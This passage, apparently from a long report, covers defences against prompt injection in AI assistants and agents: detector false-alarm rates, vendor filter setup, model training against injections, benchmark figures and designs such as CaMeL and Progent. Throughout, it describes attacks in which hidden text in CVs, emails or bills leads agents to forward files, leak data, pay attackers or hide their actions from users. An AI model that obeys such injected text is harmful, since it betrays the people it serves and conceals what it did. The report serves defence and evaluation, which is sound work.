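Catching more attacks hardly changes the result. A detector that caught all 100 would add only 10 true alarms, and the 9,999 false ones would remain. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless messages.

Most tests are too small to confirm such a low rate. Several of Liu's detectors flagged none of the 1,533 harmless results from τ-bench, but by the usual statistical rule, a detector with that record could still have a false positive rate of up to about 0.2%, or some 2,000 false alarms per million harmless messages.

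If the assistant discards flagged messages, the company loses 9,999 genuine emails, and if an employee instead spends a minute checking each flagged message, the work takes about 168 hours. False alarms are a bigger problem for agents, because a task can involve several tool results and one false alarm may be enough to stop it. AgentDojo's tasks produced about 3.5 tool results each in Liu's test, so a 1% false positive rate would block roughly 3% of tasks if the errors were independent.

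### Tests of commercial filters in 2026

Liu's study covers only detectors that anyone can download or license. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom works for a filter vendor, compared 33 filters, some of them commercial, from 17 developers. They tested prompt injection detection on two public collections of prompts. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, caught 95.6% of the injections and wrongly flagged 14.4% of the harmless prompts. PIGuard caught 92.1% and wrongly flagged 0.3%.

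At these rates, Lakera Guard would raise about 96 true alarms and 144,000 false ones in the million-message example, and PIGuard would raise about 92 true and 3,000 false. In another part of the study, Lakera Guard also flagged 20.3% of 300 ordinary harmless requests. Waibl and colleagues ran it with its default settings, and a customer might find better ones.

PIGuard had a false positive rate of 0.3% when Waibl and colleagues tested it on standalone prompts, but 29.5% when Liu tested it on AgentDojo, using the records and confirmations that tools return. A vendor's false positive rate is therefore of little use to a buyer unless the test used text like the buyer's own. Both studies used fixed attacks, so neither measured how well these products would work against an attacker who adapts.

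The largest general models also make many false alarms. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tests models as detectors on web pages, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false positive rate of the leading models but still rejected 3.8% to 4.8% of the harmless pages. Converting pages to Markdown, a simple text format, lowered the detection rate by about 14 to 16 percentage points, even though the full injection remained.

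### Why content moderation misses injections

A content moderation filter checks whether a text concerns a harmful subject, such as violence, hate or self-harm. A hidden instruction for the recruiting assistant to forward the other applicants' files to an email address concerns none of these. The same instruction could be legitimate if the recruiter had typed it. It is an attack because of who wrote it and where, which a moderation filter doesn't check. The filter may also block a harmless document, such as a news report about a murder.

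Vendors usually distinguish content moderation from injection detection. AWS's Bedrock documentation page *Using the API* lists violence, hate, sexual content, insults and misconduct as categories for the content filter. A separate check covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and prompt leakage (getting a model to reveal its system prompt). A developer who requests only the content filter gets no injection detection.

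Waibl and colleagues provide a rough measure of how well models detect injections when asked about harm. They had general models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, classify each prompt as harmful or not. The best caught 69.2% of the injections, well below the rates of the two best dedicated detectors. The researchers note that asking about injections instead might have narrowed the gap. Many of the test prompts probably sounded hostile, so a polite request to move a candidate to the interview stage would be even harder to catch this way.

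Performance on harmful content is also a poor guide to performance on injections. OpenAI's moderation service caught 74.1% of the harmful requests in the same study, but Waibl and colleagues didn't test it on injections because it isn't meant to detect them.

An injection detector can also make a poor moderation filter. In the study's jailbreak tests, Lakera Guard flagged 81.9% of harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak language. Waibl and colleagues count these as errors because they were measuring harmful intent, but a company that wants to detect attempts to manipulate its assistant might want such requests flagged.

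### Setting up a vendor's filter

A filter checks only the text that the developer sets it up to receive. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that a developer's system prompt can look like an attack, since both may tell the model what role to play. To keep the filter from blocking the developer's own instructions, Bedrock requires the developer to put the user's text inside special tags.

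The filter looks for prompt attacks only inside these tags when an application sends a prompt to Bedrock through the InvokeModel call or its streaming version. If there are no tags, it doesn't check for attacks at all. A developer can therefore switch the filter on, see it listed as active, and have no protection against injection.

According to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*, the tags work only with InvokeModel and its streaming version. An application that calls a model through Converse has to mark the text with a separate field in the request, so tags copied from an InvokeModel example will not have the intended effect there.

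Even correct tags may cover the wrong text. AWS defines a prompt attack as something in a user's prompt, and its examples show a user typing an attack into a banking assistant. In the recruiting assistant, the recruiter is the user and the attack is in the CV. If the developer tags only the recruiter's request, the filter will examine text that almost certainly contains no attack and will skip the CV.

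Barking Iguana's *Defending a Bedrock App Against Prompt Injection*, a practitioner's blog post written with the help of a language model, describes two further gaps. AWS's example for applications that search documents treats the search results as trusted, so the filter doesn't check them. With Converse, the filter doesn't check the results of tool calls, so an injection in an email that an agent fetches would reach the model undetected. A developer can close the first gap by marking the documents for checking, and can send other text to the filter in a separate call. The post also recommends giving the tags a new random ending in every request to prevent tag spoofing.

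The developer must also choose a detector's strength and what happens when it flags a prompt. AWS offers four strength settings, from none to high, but its instructions give no detection or false positive rates for them, so customers have to measure these themselves. Customers can either block a flagged prompt or only report it. A newer kind of check, described in AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, returns a score between 0 and 1 and never blocks anything, so the developer has to decide how the application responds to the score.

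### Where detectors still help

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to deploy and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Similarly, *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) reports that detectors often do well on static benchmarks but that sophisticated attackers can defeat them. Most of today's CV injections seem to be the easier kind to detect, since Zhang and colleagues found only plain, readable instructions in real applications.

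A separate check for injections can help even if the same model runs the check and performs the task. In *BrowseSafe++*, 15 models carried out tasks on web pages and, in a separate test, classified each page by whether it contained an attack. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged it in the detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5. IBM is right that one text can fool both the detector and the assistant, but a text that wasn't designed to fool both often fools only the assistant.

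Rejecting every text that contains an injection can block tasks the model might have completed correctly by ignoring the injection. In tests by Qin and colleagues, Qwen3-8B resisted all 500 attacks with either of their two strongest prompt templates. PromptGuard would still have rejected all 500 texts, and Protect AI's detector would have rejected 92% of them. An attacker could exploit this by adding an obvious injection to an email thread, so that the assistant discards the thread and its owner never hears about it.

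Qin and colleagues propose a detector that also predicts whether the model will obey the injected instruction. In the same task, it rejected at most 12.4% of the texts that the model could have handled safely, and let through successful attacks in at most 3.8% of cases. It needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies that rent a commercial model generally don't have. Those companies can still choose a milder response than rejection. For example, a recruiting assistant could withhold its score and show the suspicious line to the recruiter, who can then decide whether it is an attempt to cheat or a watermark left by a file converter.

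## Have newer models made the usual advice sufficient?

Filters and careful prompt wording don't change the model itself. The companies that build models can also train them to ignore injected instructions, such as the hidden line in a CV, and IBM's advice to use a newer model depends on how well that training works. The leading models of 2026 resist injections much better than their predecessors, but attackers who adapt still get past them, and a newer model is sometimes less resistant than the one it replaces.

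### How models learn to rank instructions

Model makers train their models to weigh instructions according to their source. The maker's own rules usually come first, the developer's system prompt second and the user's requests third. Instructions in documents, web pages and other tool results come last and carry no authority. OpenAI calls this order the instruction hierarchy.

Trainers teach the order of priority with examples in which a lower-ranking text conflicts with a higher-ranking one, and reward the answer that follows the higher one. In the recruiting example, the model would see a CV containing an instruction to approve the candidate, and would be rewarded for scoring the candidate's skills and experience as if the instruction weren't there. Trainers also need examples without conflict, or the model might learn to refuse ordinary requests.

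Rank doesn't settle every case. Suppose the recruiter asks the assistant to follow the steps in the company's hiring policy. The policy is a document, but the assistant should now obey it. If a passage in the CV looks like hiring policy, the assistant has to judge whether it really is, and an attacker can exploit that uncertainty.

This may be part of why models resist direct attacks better than indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6, which had a low failure rate when the attacker typed to the model and a higher one when the attack arrived through tools and outside content.

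### StruQ and SecAlign

StruQ, the Berkeley method, gives outside text its own channel within the single sequence that the model reads. It has three steps:

1. A front end, which is ordinary program code, puts the request and the outside text in separate sections and marks them with tokens reserved for that purpose.
2. The front end deletes any reserved tokens from the outside text, so that an attacker can't forge the start of a new instruction section.
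3. The developers fine-tune the model on examples in this format. In some of them, the data section contains an injected instruction, and the correct answer carries out only the request in the instruction section.

The first two steps resemble the escaped delimiters that Android Developers recommend. The third step goes further, because it changes the model itself.

SecAlign keeps StruQ's separate channels but changes the training. For each input containing an injection, the trainers prepare one answer that does the user's task and another that obeys the injection. They then train the model to make the first answer more likely relative to the second. StruQ's training uses only the first kind of answer, so the model gets no examples of what to avoid. Meta SecAlign applies SecAlign's method to larger Llama models and is meant to protect agents as well.

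Nasr and colleagues broke both methods. Against StruQ, their reinforcement learning attack placed text before the data to make the defended model print a fixed phrase, and it succeeded in every case they tested. One successful text was disguised as a system message that required the attacker's phrase on the first line of the answer, as a "validation token" for the software receiving it. Such a message needs no reserved tokens, so the front end has nothing to delete. Chawin Sitawarin, who helped develop StruQ, was also one of the main contributors to the study.

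Meta SecAlign's developers reported that AgentDojo's static attack succeeded against the model 2% of the time. The adaptive search attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 100% against an ordinary Llama model of the same size. The training therefore reduced the adaptive attack's success rate by only four percentage points, although the static result suggested a near-complete fix.

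Many of the successful attacks on trained models imitated a system prompt, which suggests that the models had learned to recognize authority partly by how it sounds. A result Willison quotes from the research on role confusion supports this. When the researchers reworded attacks to remove their telltale style while keeping their meaning to a human reader, average success fell from 61% to 10%.

Nasr and colleagues point out that only one kind of training made image recognition models meaningfully robust. This method generated new attacks against the model throughout training, but it protected only against the kinds of attack it generated.

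### Training against an attacker that improves

Google and OpenAI now train their models in a similar way. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to write realistic injections aimed at sensitive information, and fine-tuned Gemini to ignore them and answer the user's original request. It reported a lower attack success rate without a significant loss of performance on normal tasks. According to the trade news site SecurityBrief, simpler defenses in the same programme had done well against basic attacks but worse against adaptive ones.

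OpenAI tested its automated attacker, GPT-Red, on an older model, GPT-5.1, in scenarios from a public contest that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. In a 2025 contest held by Nasr and colleagues, people had done better than automated attackers. People had different amounts of help and time in the two comparisons, but a company that tests only with human experts may now miss most of its model's weaknesses.

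OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the account of the model's tests that OpenAI published when it released the model, reports the results of training against GPT-Red. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%. It resisted users' attempts to override the developer's instructions 99.99% of the time.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train the model and to test it, so the internal figures may overstate how well the model resists attackers that use different methods. For jailbreaks, OpenAI addressed this problem by taking half of its fixed test prompts from an attacker not used in training.

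To test a less conventional injection, OpenAI also gave each model a browsing task on a computer with no internet connection and left a simulated message board in the browser's stored files. The board contained instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, followed such instructions in 52% of samples. GPT-6 Astra engaged with the board in 27% of samples but never followed them.

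### Which figures can be compared

For an outside check, OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and runs public contests to attack them. Gray Swan's benchmark contains 1,810 attacks from its 2026 contests and covers coding, computer use and other tool use. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

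News sites and consultancies have collected similar figures for Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat quotes a system card Anthropic published in February 2026, and Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, quotes the June card for Claude Fable 5. The most useful figure for Google comes from Kurakin and colleagues' study, in which a swarm of cooperating agents attacked Gemini 4 Argon.

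The last column of the table gives the figure that each result can reasonably be set against.

| Result | How the testers got it | Comparable figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% | Fixed attacks, 15 attempts per scenario, safeguards on | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% |
| Claude Fable 5, coding: 0.41% | Adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | Claude Opus 4.8: 2.09% |
| Anthropic's card of February 2026: 57.1% | 200 attempts, safeguards on | Safeguards off: 78.6% |
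| Claude Opus 4.5: 63% | Strong attacks, 100 attempts | One attempt: 4.7%; ten attempts: 33.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon: 34% | Adaptive swarm, up to 320 queries, safeguards off | Up to 150 queries: 13% |

Comparisons between rows are much less reliable. OpenAI's 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, while Anthropic's 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 is probably a rate per attempt. If so, and if the attempts were independent, 200 attempts on Claude Fable 5 would have about a 56% chance of at least one success. The attacks and the tasks also differed, so the figures don't show that Claude Fable 5 is about 20 times as secure as GPT-6 Astra.

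Even the first row may overstate how much the model itself improved. OpenAI attaches the words "safeguards-enabled" only to GPT-6 Astra, so part of the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol may come from filters outside the model. Gray Swan also used a fixed set of attacks that people had developed against earlier models. Jain and colleagues found that attacks carry over poorly from one model to another, which gives any new model an advantage in such a test. An attacker who worked on GPT-6 Astra directly would probably achieve a success rate above 8.5%.

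The effect of safeguards is clearest in the February figures. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the second figure to 57.1%, so a persistent attacker still succeeded more often than not. Anthropic has released several stronger models since then.

VentureBeat gives another example of figures that can't be compared directly. OpenAI published a robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, measured against known attacks of one kind. Anthropic published an attack success rate of 31.5% per attempt for a browser agent without safeguards, measured in 129 test environments against an attacker that adapted as it went. A buyer might conclude that Anthropic's model is far weaker, when the main difference could be that Anthropic ran a harder test and published the result.

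Google publishes less in its system cards. VentureBeat reports that the card for Gemini 3 contains no injection figure. Google does test against adaptive attackers, and *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a demanding method. The attacking program has to write a single injection that extracts private information from many different conversations, because a real attacker wouldn't know what the user had been discussing. In one version, the program receives a probability score from the target model after each try, which is more help than most outsiders would get.

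### Public contests

Contests make different companies' models easier to compare because participants attack them under the same rules. Gray Swan ran one such contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with the UK and US governments' AI security institutes and several model makers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports more than 272,000 attacks by 464 participants on 13 models. No model resisted every attack, and the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least.

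An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then hid it from the user in its final answer. The recruiting assistant, for example, would have to forward the other applicants' files and then return a normal-looking assessment. The rates therefore leave out attacks that took over the agent in a way an attentive user could have noticed.

In a similar contest in 2025, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts on 22 models succeeded, or 3.4%, according to Gray Swan (2025). The overall rate in the 2026 contest was about 3%. The similar rates don't show that models stopped improving, because the later contest required concealment, covered different tasks and tested newer models, and participants in both could concentrate on whatever was working.

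Some recent systems have withstood many injection attempts. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed, and concludes that training does seem to make these attacks much harder. He still advises against any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed. Even if all 6,000 attempts were equally good, zero successes would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 1 in 2,000.

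### When a newer model does worse

A new model version can be less safe than the last, contrary to what IBM's comparison with a software patch implies. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's own robustness score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5, so the share of attacks that worked rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. Anthropic also reported that one of its 2026 models did worse than the older Claude Opus 4.7 against injections in coding tasks.

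More recent models have mostly become better at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every injection test, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in production. Claude Mythos 5 had set a record on Gray Swan's benchmark in June, and Anthropic calls the later Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to that date on an external injection benchmark.

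In Anthropic's wider audit of Claude Mythos 5.1's behaviour, described in the same card, the model was somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it couldn't verify. A benchmark score can hide this weakness. Anthropic didn't present it as an injection result, but the fake access notice in the AgentDojo attack contained such a claim, and a candidate could write one into a CV.

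A developer who switches models for security therefore has to look up the figures for that specific model and kind of work. These figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic released its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026 with a new set of injection tests.

### Do delimiters and reminders still add anything?

No study seems to have established whether the usual advice is sufficient for the leading models of late 2026. Researchers would have to run the same adaptive attack on the same model twice, once with the delimiters or reminders and once without. The figures companies publish with and without safeguards don't help, because those safeguards are the company's own protections, not the wording a developer adds to a prompt.

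The closest evidence comes from two 2025 models in tests by Nasr and colleagues. Against the search attack, spotlighting added no measurable protection to Meta SecAlign beyond that from its training, but it added a fair amount to GPT-5 Mini. With only two models, it is hard to tell which result is typical.

OpenAI has tested a different kind of reminder on its newest models: a written policy in the prompt that tells the agent when to stop and ask for approval. In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, OpenAI measured how often an agent caused harm that nobody had asked for, such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak, with and without the policy. The policy reduced the rate from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

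That test included no attacker, so it can't settle the question about injections. It does suggest that a written reminder helps less once training has taught the model the same behaviour. GPT-6 Astra's data leak rate was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

It is just as uncertain whether advice from 2023 and 2024 applies to current models. In tests with fixed attacks, written warnings ranged from almost useless to quite effective depending on the model, so a result for an old model is weak evidence about a new one.

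Delimiters are easy to use, and a developer who already has them in place has no strong reason to remove them. But if a guide's estimate of how much protection they provide is based on tests from 2024, it applies to models that most of the guide's readers no longer use.

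## Does limiting what the system can do work better?

Even the most resistant models of 2026 follow some injected instructions. A developer can assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model and limit what the model can then do. In tests so far, such limits have prevented unauthorized actions far more reliably than prompt wording or detectors, even when the attacker adapts. But the strictest limits also stop the system from finishing many ordinary tasks, and none of them reliably keeps false text out of an answer.

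Suppose an email assistant can search a manager's mailbox, read messages from anyone, and send or delete mail. A supplier asks when the company will pay its invoice, and the manager tells the assistant to reply with the information the supplier wants. The supplier's message also contains a hidden instruction to find the prices competing suppliers have offered and send them to an outside address.

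*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a similar assistant. An attacker may want to leak private information, send messages in the user's name, or hide mail from the user, for example by deleting an urgent notice. If the assistant has no limits, one hidden line could make it do all of this.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving the assistant only the access its task needs. Answering the supplier doesn't require deleting anything, so the developer can remove the delete tool. The hidden line then can't get the assistant to delete mail.

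Sending is harder to restrict. An assistant that can write only to colleagues couldn't answer the supplier, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an injection could still make it ask a coworker to approve a risky action or ignore an alert. If the assistant can reply only to the person who wrote, the hidden line could still make it include the competitors' prices in the reply.

The developer therefore has to restrict what the assistant can read as well. If its search tool returns only this supplier's invoices and correspondence, the assistant has no competing prices to leak, but it also can't tell the manager which supplier is cheapest. Different tasks need different access, and the model that reads the supplier's message shouldn't decide which access to grant.

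David C borrows a rule from Willison and Bista that offers a way to choose. When a model reads a text, its privileges drop to those of whoever wrote it. The assistant has the manager's access until it opens the supplier's message, and the supplier's access afterwards. The supplier can't search the manager's mailbox or send mail as the manager, so the hidden line can't make the assistant do either, even if it fools the model. But it can still make the assistant give the manager a false summary.

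Applied strictly, the rule also stops the assistant from sending the reply the manager asked for. The assistant's access has to stay reduced as long as the supplier's text remains in the model's input, because the hidden line could take effect at any later step. To summarize 50 messages, the assistant can keep only the access that all 50 senders share.

### Fixed checks on tool calls

A developer can also put program code between the model and its tools. The model proposes a call, such as sending a message to a certain address, and the code refuses it unless a rule allows it. The code compares the address with the rule and doesn't interpret the email, so persuasive wording has no effect on it. If the only rule allows one message to the supplier, the hidden line can't make the model send anything elsewhere, but it can still make the model add information to the permitted reply.

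In Progent, a system that Shi and colleagues introduced in 2025, a language model writes these rules from the user's request and can revise them during the task, while ordinary code enforces them. This saves people from writing the rules by hand, but it gives the attacker another model to manipulate.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tried to bypass Progent in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They work for LaunchSafe, which makes security tools for agents. On part of AgentDojo, a standard attack on a small open model succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defense and 4.2% with Progent. The researchers then wrote an injection that presented the attacker's action as already authorized, hoping the rule-writing model would allow it. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

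That result is encouraging but weak evidence, because the researchers tried only one attack template and did not optimize it. They suspect that the disguise also made the command less persuasive to the agent. With Progent, the share of tasks completed under the standard attack also fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

### Human approval

The assistant can also show each message to the manager and wait for approval before sending it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a vigilant user to catch many attacks this way. Checking a message takes fairly little effort on a computer screen but much more through a voice interface. Even a careful reader can miss information that an injection has encoded in invisible characters.

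Many users are not that vigilant. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Each approval request described the action in plain language.

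One group of 34 people had to approve or reject every action, and they approved 40.3% of the unwanted ones. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. One of the seven unwanted actions was a fairly harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved. Excluding that call, they still approved 32% of the unwanted actions.

Asking people for approval less often didn't make them more careful. For a second group, a model automatically allowed eight necessary actions and passed the other ten actions to the user, including all seven unwanted ones. Although most of the requests these participants saw were for unwanted actions, they approved 46.1% of them.

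A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about unwanted actions, they approved 66.8% of them.

Yan's study involved no attacker and put nobody's real money or mail at risk. A request to send price lists to a stranger might look more suspicious than an offer of travel insurance, but an attacker can word an injection so that the action looks like part of the job.

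Some users stop reading the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files and finds that user approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

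Products differ in what they let users decide. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), ChatGPT Actions lets users allow or deny an action. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, can also let users edit the action, so the manager could delete a suspicious paragraph and send the rest. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code lets users decide in advance which actions to allow, deny or ask about. Yan's results suggest that such rules add little protection if users mostly choose to be asked.

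### Planning before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that restrict an agent in advance, so its security doesn't depend on recognizing an attack. The last column shows what an injection can still do.

| Design | How it works | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Outside text can't influence the choice, but the model can't use that text either |
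| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | An injection can change the contents of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | An injection can falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text without tools | An injection can falsify what the reading model writes |
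| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before the program handles outside text | An injection can falsify the data that the program uses |
| Context minimization | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its final answer | An injection can still work through a document that remains in the input |

Suppose the manager asks the assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. With plan-then-execute, the assistant first plans both steps, reading the calendar and then emailing the boss. A hidden line in a calendar invitation can change what the email says, but it can't add a second email or change the recipient named in the plan.

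The supplier's message is more dangerous because the assistant has to read it to learn what to look up. The hidden line can influence both planned steps, the search and the reply. It could make the assistant search for the competitors' prices and encode them invisibly in the reply.

In the dual LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023, the planning model never sees the message. The reading model stores its answer in a variable, which the planning model can insert into a reply without seeing the contents. The hidden line can't make the planning model call another tool, but it can still control what the reading model writes. The reply could contain false information or a new injection aimed at the recipient's assistant.

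Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the map-reduce and dual LLM designs for screening CVs. If a separate model without tools scores each CV, a line of white text in one CV can still raise that applicant's score, but it can't affect how the system reads the other CVs or make the system forward them to anyone.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute designs and adds policies about where data may go. For the supplier's message, the planning model might write a program like this simplified one:

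```
message = read_email(selected_message)
invoice = reading_model("Which invoice is this about?", message)
date    = look_up_payment_date(invoice)
send_email(to=supplier, body=date)
```

CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. The planning model writes the program from the manager's request alone, without seeing the supplier's message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program.
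3. When the program needs a fact from the message, the interpreter calls the reading model, which has no tools. The answer goes into a variable that the planning model can't read.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and who may read it. In this program, it records that the payment date depends on the supplier's message as well as the company's accounts.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks this information against the security policies. If they don't allow the call, it can block the call or ask the user.

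The hidden line reaches only the reading model. It can't add a search for competing prices because the program has no such step, but it could make the reading model return the number of another company's invoice. The program would then look up that company's payment date, and the assistant would send it in the reply unless a policy allowed only the company named on an invoice to receive its details.

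CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add steps to the program and that no tool call goes ahead if it violates the policies. This holds whatever the injected text contains and however often the attacker tries, because CaMeL is designed for the case where the reading model follows the injection. An injection can still influence choices that the program contains. For example, if the program adds a calendar event only when a message is a meeting request, a fake meeting request can cause it to add one.

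Narisetty and colleagues set out the assumptions behind such designs. The user's own request must be trustworthy, which it isn't if the manager pastes in text from a stranger. The system must correctly record the source of each piece of data, and the attacker must not control the code that enforces the policies.

Information can also leak indirectly. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks. In one, the attacker makes the program stop with an error only if a private value has certain contents. An attacker who can see whether the program stopped then learns something about that value.

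Policies are hard to write because genuine and false data can come from the same place. For example, the manager might ask the assistant to pay a bill that contains the account number. Ma and colleagues describe an attack in which the bill contains a notice that the payment details have changed. PIGuard, a detector, let the notice through because it contained no obvious command, and the agent paid the attacker.

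A fixed plan wouldn't have prevented this, since reading the bill and paying it were the right steps. A policy against using account numbers from outside documents would have prevented it, but would also block legitimate bills. The company could keep a list of approved accounts, but someone would have to maintain it. Alternatively, the interpreter could ask the manager, who might approve without checking.

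CaMeL is not designed to stop false content that triggers no tool. The supplier could falsely write that the manager has already agreed to a higher price. The assistant would repeat this in its summary, and if the manager believed it, they might approve the payment personally.

### Tests of CaMeL and Progent

CaMeL's developers reported only a small loss of usefulness. According to Narisetty and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 84% without protection. No injection succeeded under the design's assumptions. CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

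In 2026, Ma and colleagues confirmed the security but found a much greater loss of usefulness. They tested five models with an adaptive attacker that saw only how often an injection succeeded. Each cell shows the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack, followed by the share of adaptive attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No defense | CaMeL | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 66.7% / 52.4% | 26.3% / 0.0% | 63.2% / 7.7% |
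| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2% / 8.7% | 52.6% / 1.8% | 73.7% / 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% / 34.7% | 28.1% / 0.3% | 57.9% / 3.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% / 16.5% | 38.6% / 0.5% | 78.9% / 4.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% / 1.8% | 40.4% / 0.5% | 63.2% / 0.5% |

CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 25 to 51 percentage points, while Progent reduced it by at most 11. The choice of models probably explains some of the gap between these figures and the developers' 77%. The models are mostly smaller and cheaper, and CaMeL's planning model has to write a working program without seeing the data. Ma and colleagues also left out one of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks.

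With CaMeL, the Claude Haiku 4.5 agent completed 30 percentage points fewer tasks, while attack success fell by only 1.3 points. That looks like a poor tradeoff, but the attacker had only six rounds to improve each injection. A more persistent attacker might overcome the model's own resistance, whereas CaMeL's guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker's effort.

Limits are especially valuable when the user lets a document decide what the agent does, for example by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. An attacker can then disguise an injection as another item on the list. In 24 attack cases of this kind on GPT-4o mini, the adaptive attack succeeded 54% of the time against PIGuard and 8% against Progent. On many such tasks, Progent gave the agent only read-only tools, which blocks the attack but would also block legitimate items that require an action.

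Designs that depend on an initial plan do much worse on tasks that no one can fully plan in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan. They created 60 tasks that all require replanning and include helpful instructions from outside sources, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first.

CaMeL completed none of these tasks, so the lack of successful attacks against it is only weak evidence that it is secure. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 7%, compared with 53% for the unprotected agent. Meta SecAlign, the model trained to resist injections, completed 55%, but 9% of attacks against it succeeded even though they were not adaptive.

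Li and colleagues blame CaMeL's result on its fixed program. Missing policies may also have contributed. CaMeL needs extensive policies for each group of tasks, which is why Ma and colleagues excluded it from their own tests on these tasks. Either way, a company could probably use such a design to send schedules and answer routine invoice questions, but not to work through a whole inbox of varied requests.

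Agents that use a command line are also hard to restrict, because harmless-looking commands can do harm in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can only find and move files. An injection could still make it move sensitive files to a public network drive. Nguyen and colleagues adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to a coding agent that uses the command line. Neither measurably reduced attack success, and Progent cut the share of tasks completed by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with usefulness data. Nguyen and colleagues caution that these results apply to their adaptations, not to every version of the two designs.

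### Passing on only simple data types

CaMeL loses some usefulness because its planning model receives no information from the outside text. In type-directed privilege separation, Jacob and colleagues let the reading model pass information to the planning model, but only as numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer wrote. These forms are too restricted to hold an instruction.

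For the supplier's message, the reading model could choose "asks about payment" from a list of request types and add the invoice number. The planning model could then choose the next step from the request type and invoice number, without reading the message itself.

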